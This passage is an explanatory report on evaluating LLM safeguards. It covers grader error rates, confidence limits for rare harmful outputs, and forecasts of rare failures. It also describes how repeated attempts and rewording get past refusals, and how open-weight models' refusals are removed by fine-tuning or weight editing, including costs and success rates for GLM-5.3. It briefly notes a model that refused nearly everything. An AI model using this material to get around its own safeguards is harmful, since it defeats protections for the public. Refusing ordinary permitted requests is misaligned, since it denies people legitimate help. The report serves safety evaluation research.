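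Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, taking four answers to each. A language model graded whether each answer violated OpenAI's policy. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on openly malicious ones. The comparison of smaller models is better evidence for the training method, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on other requests, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

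Yuan and colleagues also graded how serious the unsafe answers were. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. An ordinary residual rate would miss this difference and treat the two models as equal if they gave unsafe answers equally often. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures in their controlled comparison were also mostly minor. If so, a count of unsafe answers makes the new method look worse than it is.

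A test that looks for refusals can penalize models trained to give safe completions. ADL's test used ten prompts and searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I must decline" and for words that suggest harmful content. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100, while the older GPT-4o scored 94. The test flagged harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's answers and none of GPT-4o's. ADL acknowledges that safe completions may explain some of the difference. Its list of harmful words includes "racist" and "discriminate", which are hard to avoid when explaining why a racist claim is wrong. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 99, partly because it refused nearly everything. ADL treated it as an outlier and left it out of most of its results.

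OpenAI's method hasn't replaced refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe and informative answers, and proposes making refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. Graders will have to judge more answers that decline a request but help with part of it.

### How grader errors distort small rates

Testers usually check automatic graders against human judgments, even though people disagree about some outputs. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) did this with 300 requests and responses labeled by experts, who judged 110 of the responses harmful by majority vote. The table shows how five graders did on the same set.

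| Grader | Agreed with the experts | Harmless responses marked harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The search for refusal phrases did little better than a coin toss because it marked every response without one as harmful. Llama Guard instead missed most of the harmful responses. HarmBench's classifier had agreed with people about 93% of the time on its creators' data. The lower figure here may be partly due to the harmless requests that Chao and colleagues included in the set, but it shows that a grader's accuracy on one test doesn't carry over to another.

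Even a good grader can badly distort a low residual rate. Let x be the true residual rate, p the share of harmless outputs that the grader marks as harmful, and q the share of harmful outputs that it misses. The measured residual rate is then

x(1 − q) + (1 − x)p.

A grader with the error rates of Llama 3 70B would make a model with a true residual rate of 1% appear to have a rate of 12.4%. That is probably too pessimistic, because today's graders are likely better and most refusals are much easier to recognize than the responses in this set. But even a grader that marks 2% of harmless outputs as harmful and misses 5% of harmful ones would make the same model's rate appear to be about 2.9%.

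| True residual rate | Measured residual rate | Share of marked outputs that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 71% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

The first model lets through 50 times as many harmful outputs as the last, yet its measured rate is only about three times as high. In the last row, nearly all the outputs the grader marks as harmful are harmless. If a developer cut a model's true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

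A tester can use the formula to correct for p and q when they are known and constant, but in practice they vary between models. The grader has more chances to be wrong about a model that discusses a dangerous subject safely and at length than about one that refuses in one sentence, so its mistakes can put the models in the wrong order.

The simplest remedy is for people to check every output that the grader marks as harmful. In a test of 10,000 harmful requests with a true residual rate of 1%, they would read about 293 outputs, of which 95 are harmful. The other five harmful outputs are among the 9,707 that the grader passed, and they are much harder to find because a random sample of 500 passed outputs would most likely contain none. A test meant to support a claim of 99.9% therefore needs either a grader that hardly ever misses harmful outputs or a lot of human reading.

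Yuan and colleagues had three to five people review each pair of answers to 2,000 requests, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe and 85% of o3's, so they agreed with the automatic grader about which model is safer, but they could still have disagreed with it about many individual answers. Reviewers without specialist knowledge may also be unable to tell whether a technical answer would work. CAISI's biology test doesn't measure whether an answer is correct either, only whether the model complies and how much detail it gives.

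### When refusals interfere with capability tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do a task, while a refusal test measures whether it will. Testers often have to use the same dangerous tasks for both, so in a capability test a refusal looks like the model can't do the task.

In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, since CAISI found that it turned down most openly malicious hacking requests. Claude's missing score isn't evidence that it is bad at hacking. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and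 biology.

When a model refuses only some of the tasks in a test, its score can be misleading. If it refuses a share d of the tasks and succeeds at a share c of the ones it attempts, its overall score is (1 − d)c. A model that refuses half the tasks and solves 80% of the rest scores 40%, the same as a model that refuses nothing and solves 40%. If both have open weights and someone removes their refusals, the first could score 80%, while the second would stay at 40%. Excluding refused tasks from the score doesn't fully solve this, because a model is likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, and its ability on those may differ from its ability on the rest.

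A model that can't do a task produces no harmful output, so a strict grader will count the attempt as intercepted even if the model didn't refuse. The same model might succeed after further training or with better tools. A weak model's low residual rate may therefore reflect its lack of ability more than its safeguards.

CAISI deals with this by testing versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models with the filters off when it measures capabilities, and with the filters on when it measures safeguards. With filters off, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 38.1% of the goals in a test of building software exploits, and GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4%. The public can't use that version of Claude, but anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the weaker model may be more useful to an attacker. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos presumably meant this by "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

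CAISI left every model's refusal training in place, even in the capability tests. Any task a model declined would have lowered its score, so the scores may understate what the model can do. To measure an open-weight model's full ability, a tester has to remove the refusals first, as an attacker would.

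## Residual rates and when they matter

If a model produces no harmful output in a test of 300 harmful requests, its measured residual rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would pass this test about 74% of the time. The number of requests in a test limits how low a rate it can establish. Whether a rate is low enough depends on how often people make harmful requests, what they can do with the answers, and how much damage would follow.

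### How low a rate a test can establish

If a model's true residual rate is x, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower than x. Setting (1 − x)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for x gives an upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A tester therefore needs about 300 clean trials to support a rate below 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

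Drug researchers call 3/n the "rule of three" and use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that nobody had in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical journals have discussed it since 1975, and regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial without side effects doesn't prove that a drug has none, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a language model, that means asking how many harmful outputs the grader misses. The limit also depends on the confidence level, which researchers can choose, according to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 460 trials with no harmful outputs.

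Requiring zero failures in a test would reject many models that meet the target failure rate. If the target is 0.1%, a model with a true rate of 0.05% would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 78% of the time. A tester who accepts a few failures needs a way to calculate confidence limits for a small measured rate.

The usual error bar is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate. It assumes that measured rates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve, which is badly wrong when failures are rare. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, and it calculates the standard error from the possible true rate, not the measured rate. Its two ends are

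(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 3 failures in 300 | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 30 failures in 3,000 | 0.6% to 1.4% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

When a test of 300 trials finds no failures, the usual 95% interval, based on the normal approximation, has zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. With three failures, it includes negative rates. By 30 failures, it nearly matches the Wilson interval. With no failures, the Wilson interval's upper limit is a little above the 1% given by the rule of three, because the Wilson interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends, while the rule of three puts it all at the upper end.

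In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The usual interval should do much worse on safety tests, because their true rates are often near zero, while the simulated rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the true residual rate is 1%, 37% of 100-request tests will have no failures, and the usual interval for those tests will run from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

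All these limits assume independent trials. Testers often expand a small set of requests by rewording or translating them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) repeated trials with the same prompt, and a similar correction widened its intervals by a median factor of 4.1, so about 17 trials were as informative as one independent trial.

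Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests and makes ten versions of each. If the model always treats the ten versions alike, the tester has only 30 independent trials. A test with no failures then supports a failure rate below about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support. The real limit is probably somewhere in between. Miller's correction can't be used to estimate it, because the correction depends on how failures cluster and this test has none. A tester should at least report the number of distinct requests as well as the number of prompts.

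### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even after 30,000 trials without a failure, evaluators know little about failures that would appear only among billions of requests. Researchers have therefore tried to predict rare failures from smaller tests by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behavior. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores in a test usually lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

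For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and a straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could learn from testing 1,000 prompts, perhaps without seeing one harmful answer, that a set of 100,000 would probably include a prompt that produces a harmful answer about once in 50 tries.

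Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of prompts could predict the worst result in a much larger set, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

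A factor of ten is a wide margin if a decision depends on whether the rate is 0.1% or 1%. Jones and colleagues also extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Their simulated users, unlike real attackers, did not adapt to the model's responses.

Even without an adaptive attacker, the forecast can fail if the test lacks a rare and unusually dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Attacks they had optimized by computer made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so a line fitted to the test scores was too low. The same thing happened with toxic prompts from real users, where the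 forecast underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven open-weight models they tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a game about avoiding traps on a grid, their method cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2.

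These results come mostly from artificial tasks and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Ergo's size. For an open-weight model, the improved forecast would also apply only to the model as released.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure failures that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The researchers alter a model's activations to make it more likely to answer harmful requests, then collect answers from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they count a harmful answer that is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original as 1/5,000 of a failure. With 500 answers, this method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while 500 answers from the original model would most likely contain no failures. The method requires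 access to the weights, which outside researchers have for any open-weight model.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time.

But Arena's repeated runs showed that a model can refuse some requests much more reliably than others. In the extreme case, 1% of prompts always produce a harmful output and the rest never do, so retrying a blocked prompt achieves nothing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the variation between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table compares the share of requests that succeed at least once in three imaginary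 models with the same 1% residual rate. One of the models follows a Beta distribution (α = 0.1, β = 9.9).

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary widely | 1% always work, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these models. Feng and colleagues make 100 attempts per request, estimate how the chance of a successful attack varies between requests, and use that to predict the attack's success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The estimates hold only for similar requests and the same attack method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack worked less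 often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

Angell and colleagues directly measured the effect of retrying by sending each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single-answer test, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, so about four in five requests never produced a harmful answer. Grader errors may inflate these results. A grader that mistook one safe answer in 10,000 for a harmful one would make 63% of requests appear to succeed at least once, even if every answer were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

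Someone whose prompt never works can reword it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 ways, without trying to get around the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

Rare failures also add up when many users each try only once. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

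### Expected harm

A residual rate describes outputs, while a decision about releasing a model depends on what happens afterwards. A simple formula connects the two:

expected harm = attempts × residual rate × chance that an output leads to harm × severity.

The table applies the formula to a frequent minor harm and a rare catastrophic one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Scam messages | Biological weapon |
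|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Residual rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that an output leads to harm | 5% | 0.1% |
| Severity of each event | $500 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $250,000 | $100 million |

The scams cause losses 500 times a year and the weapon causes a disaster about once in a thousand years, but the weapon's expected harm is still 400 times that of the scams. To bring it down to the same level, the developer would need a residual rate of 0.0025% for the weapon. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 120,000 test trials with no failures.

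A steady loss of $100 million a year has the same expected harm as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 billion. Many people would give the rare disaster more weight, since a society can absorb steady losses but may not recover from a huge one.

Multiplying the residual rate by the average chance of harm can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 1% of the people who try are experts who always get past the safeguards and have a 10% chance of causing harm with the answer. The other 99% never get past the safeguards, and would have a 0.1% chance of causing harm if they did. The residual rate is 1%, and the average chance of harm for everyone who tries is about 0.2%. Multiplying the two understates the expected harm by a factor of 50, because only the experts get answers.

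The residual rate is often the easiest factor to measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, AI increased the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The paper recommends against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

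Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula, but subtract the harm that would happen without AI and multiply the result by an exposure factor for the type of release. A public hosted service has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower factor, and open weights can have a higher one. For cyberattacks, they estimate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of a public service's to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. Many of the inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to calculate a threshold.

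### Is 99% interception enough?

A developer that measures an interception rate of 99% might conclude that a model is safe enough to publish. That argument has five premises:

1. The true interception rate is about 99%.
2. Real attackers won't do much better than the testers did.
3. Blocking 99% of requests is enough to stop most harmful projects.
4. The remaining harm is tolerable.
5. The safeguards stay in place.

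The true interception rate may be lower than the measured one. Three failures in 300 trials give a measured rate of 99%, but the Wilson interval extends down to 97.1%, which would mean almost three times as many harmful outputs. This objection is the easiest to overcome because the developer can run more trials. Running them is cheap if a model does the grading, though writing thousands of distinct requests takes more work.

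Real attackers choose their own requests and methods, but a developer can argue that most of them are less skilled than professional testers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this claim in its example argument for releasing a hosted system. It requires testers to be more competent on average than novice attackers, have comparable resources, and earn large payments for success.

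That covers novices on the day of release, but experts may publish better methods later. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and even buy jailbreaks on the black market. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk exceeded the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. With open weights, the developer can't do either for copies people already have.

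The best reason to think that stopping 99% of harmful outputs might be enough is that most harmful projects need many successful answers. If a project takes 50 answers, someone with one try at each and a 1% success rate has practically no chance of finishing it.

With unlimited retries, the same person needs about 5,000 attempts on average, assuming every request has a 1% chance of succeeding. On a hosted service, 4,950 blocked requests would probably get the account closed. On a private copy, a script that makes one attempt every ten seconds would finish in about 14 hours.

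How much retrying helps depends on how much progress a failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) models a project as a chain of milestones with a limited number of attempts, where a failure can send the attacker back to an earlier point. With ten milestones, 40 attempts and a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker has an over 99.9% chance of finishing if a failure uses up only that attempt. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance is about 1.6%. Collecting answers from a model is like the first case, since a refusal doesn't erase the answers someone already has. Breaking into a network can be more like the second, because a mistake may alert the defenders.

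The developer can reply that a script can detect refusals but not vague or wrong answers, which a novice may mistake for successes. This reply is stronger for chemistry, where checking an answer may take laboratory work, than for hacking, where the attacker can often test the code by running it.

Some projects also need little help from the model, because a person may already know most of the steps or have several ways to complete one of them. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, describe an attacker who can enter a network through either a deceptive email or a software flaw. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

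For a persistent attacker, Clymer and colleagues measure the time that safeguards add instead of the share of requests blocked. If a project takes 30 days with an unguarded model and getting around the safeguards adds 20, the attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as after 30 days without them. The benefit depends on how many people give up in between. They consider projects that take a novice more than two weeks, so the 14 hours in the earlier example would deter hardly anyone.

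**Tolerable harm.** In the invented example, $250,000 a year in scam losses could easily be less than the benefits of a widely used model. The developer would find it much harder to defend $100 million a year in expected harm from weapons. It could argue that far fewer than 100 people a year would try, or that an answer is much less likely than 0.1% to lead to an attack. Either could be true, but a test of the safeguards provides no evidence for either claim.

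Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That is reasonable for a hosted model. With open weights, a determined attacker can modify the model, so the relevant residual rate is the one after modification, which may be close to 100%. In the weapon example, that would raise the expected harm from $100 million to about $10 billion a year, even if nothing else changed.

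## Safeguard removal and the safety gap

Developers measure a model's interception rate by varying the requests while leaving the weights unchanged. Someone who has downloaded the model can change both, and nobody has tested the resulting version. CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are against prompts.

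Removing a model's refusals usually doesn't ruin the model, because refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that declines to discuss a toxin still has the relevant chemistry in its weights. Researchers have removed refusals both by training models further and by editing the weights directly. Both methods take far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and direct editing takes the least.

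### Accuracy times compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, measured how removing safeguards affects two families of open-weight models. Their paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), defines the safety gap as the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

The most direct way to measure this would be to ask each model realistic dangerous questions and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measure knowledge and willingness separately:

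- Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them probably knows more dangerous things too.
- Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A language model wrote the 1,111 requests, and StrongREJECT's grader judges the replies.

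Models rarely refuse the multiple-choice questions. If one does, Dombrowski and colleagues take whichever of the four options the model considered most likely, so the accuracy score reflects knowledge even in a model that refuses a lot. Their estimate of usable dangerous capability is then

accuracy × compliance.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.6 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% without changing accuracy, the estimate rises 19-fold to 0.57. The safety gap is the difference between the two estimates, 0.54.

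Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests before safeguard removal and up to 95% afterwards. Their accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removal hardly changed it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

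In both families, the gap grew with model size. If removing the safeguards doesn't change accuracy, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance, so a more accurate model has a larger gap for the same rise in compliance. At 95% compliance, the smallest Llama model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. As shipped, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a tester who looked only at those versions would have seen almost no increase in risk between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

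One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception because it complied with dangerous requests much more often as shipped. That makes its safety gap smaller without making it any safer. The table shows the same effect in four hypothetical models that all reach 95% compliance after their safeguards are removed.

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Compliance as shipped | Product as shipped | Product after removal | Safety gap |
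|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Stricter refusals | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Weaker refusals | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| More knowledge | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Stricter refusals widen the gap slightly and weaker ones narrow it, but a determined attacker ends up with 0.57 in all three cases. The product after removal is therefore more useful than the gap for deciding whether to release a model. Better refusal training lowers that product only if the developer can make the refusals hard to remove.

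The models Dombrowski and colleagues studied date from 2024, and newer ones have a different internal design. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) edited the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash. They reduced its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests and detected no change in capability. Some refusals of requests involving violence, sexual content and hate persisted after every edit they tried.

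### What the product leaves out

A model with no relevant knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. With 95% compliance it would score about 0.24, eight times the as-shipped score of the knowledgeable model in the worked example. Testers can correct for guessing by subtracting 0.25 from the accuracy and dividing the result by 0.75. This lowers the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%. By that measure the largest model has twice the knowledge of the smallest, so multiplying compliance by uncorrected accuracy understates how quickly the danger grows with model size.

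Multiplying two averages also treats knowledge and willingness as unrelated. This matters little once the safeguards are removed. If a model would be right 60% of the time and complies with 95% of requests, it answers between 55% and 60% of all requests correctly. As shipped, with 5% compliance, it could answer anywhere from zero to 5% of all requests correctly, because the ones it complies with may all be ones it gets wrong.

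A bigger problem is that the two scores come from different questions. A model may know plenty of textbook biology and still give poor answers about weapons, perhaps because its training data contained little about them. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of the two scores would then overstate how much help an attacker gets.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Dombrowski and colleagues had another language model rate the Llama models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Further training typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights directly barely changed them. An attacker can choose the less damaging method, so the loss of quality isn't reliable protection. Trivia answers are short, though, and damage might be more noticeable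 in a long technical project.

Answering a four-option multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than carrying out such a project. The product doesn't measure laboratory skill or the ability to keep a long series of actions on track. It also leaves out any new dangerous skill an attacker could train into the model, and it counts knowledge the attacker could have found elsewhere. A score of 0.57 doesn't mean that 57% of attackers would succeed. The product is best for comparing versions of one model, or models in one family.

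For hacking, testers can avoid some of these problems by giving the model a real program and checking whether it breaks in.

### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the company announced the model on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights.

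On September 29, Fasano and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model five months earlier and given it only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The researchers wanted to know whether an open-weight model could now do the same. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports these results:

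| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

These differences are too small to show which model is better. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes are weak evidence for that. If the two GLM models were equally good and only one of them solved each task, GLM-5.3 would solve all four about 6% of the time.

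Two longer sessions are more convincing. In one, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The sessions show that such attacks are possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

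CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, with quite different scores from Anthropic's. On the Chrome test, it gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best American model 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI takes the best of three attempts and awards partial credit, while Anthropic counts complete attacks as a share of all attempts. Their overall conclusions were closer. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, and Anthropic found it roughly level with a model announced five months before.

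Irregular, an AI security research company, also tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an openly available model.

#### What removal cost

As released, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic removed most of those refusals with about 2,200 hours of computing on specialized chips, costing roughly $4,400. The modified model refused only 2% to 12% of the requests and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. In safety gap terms, compliance rose from under 10% to at least 88% with no sign of lost knowledge, so the product of compliance and knowledge rose about ninefold or more.

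Fasano and colleagues reported that attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded 64% to 100% of the time. The 100% came from the modified model, which complied in all 50 trials of a simulated attack. The 64% came from a simple prompt sent to the unmodified model, also in 50 trials (Wilson interval 50% to 76%). An attacker could therefore get past the refusals more often than not without changing the weights. Removing the refusals made success nearly certain, and the attacker no longer needed a special prompt for each request.

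Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, because others can download the modified copy for free. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. If 1,000 people used a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the cost would average $4.40 per user. Each user would still need to rent hardware, since the model is far too big to run on a laptop.

FAR.AI estimates that some closed models are even cheaper to break. But a modified copy of GLM-5.3 keeps working, whereas the companies that host closed models can repair a filter or close an account, and the attacker may then have to pay again.

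Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own models' weights, so it gains commercially if customers come to see open weights as dangerous. Its statement that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" is harsh, given that the model refuses over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and Vonk points out that the analysis leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay. The statement is fairer if it means that the safeguards wouldn't stop someone willing to change the weights or try a few prompts.

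Sources other than Anthropic support the main findings. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", and Shi and colleagues independently removed many refusals from its smaller version. The exact cost of removing the safeguards is Anthropic's own figure, but the true cost would have to be many times higher before a criminal group couldn't afford it.

### What as-shipped refusals still prevent

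Judging by the servers in Vicens's report, most people who use an open-weight model probably never change its weights, so their copies keep the refusals that the developer trained into it. Some of those who do change the weights may have good reasons, such as analyzing malware that an ordinary model refuses to discuss.

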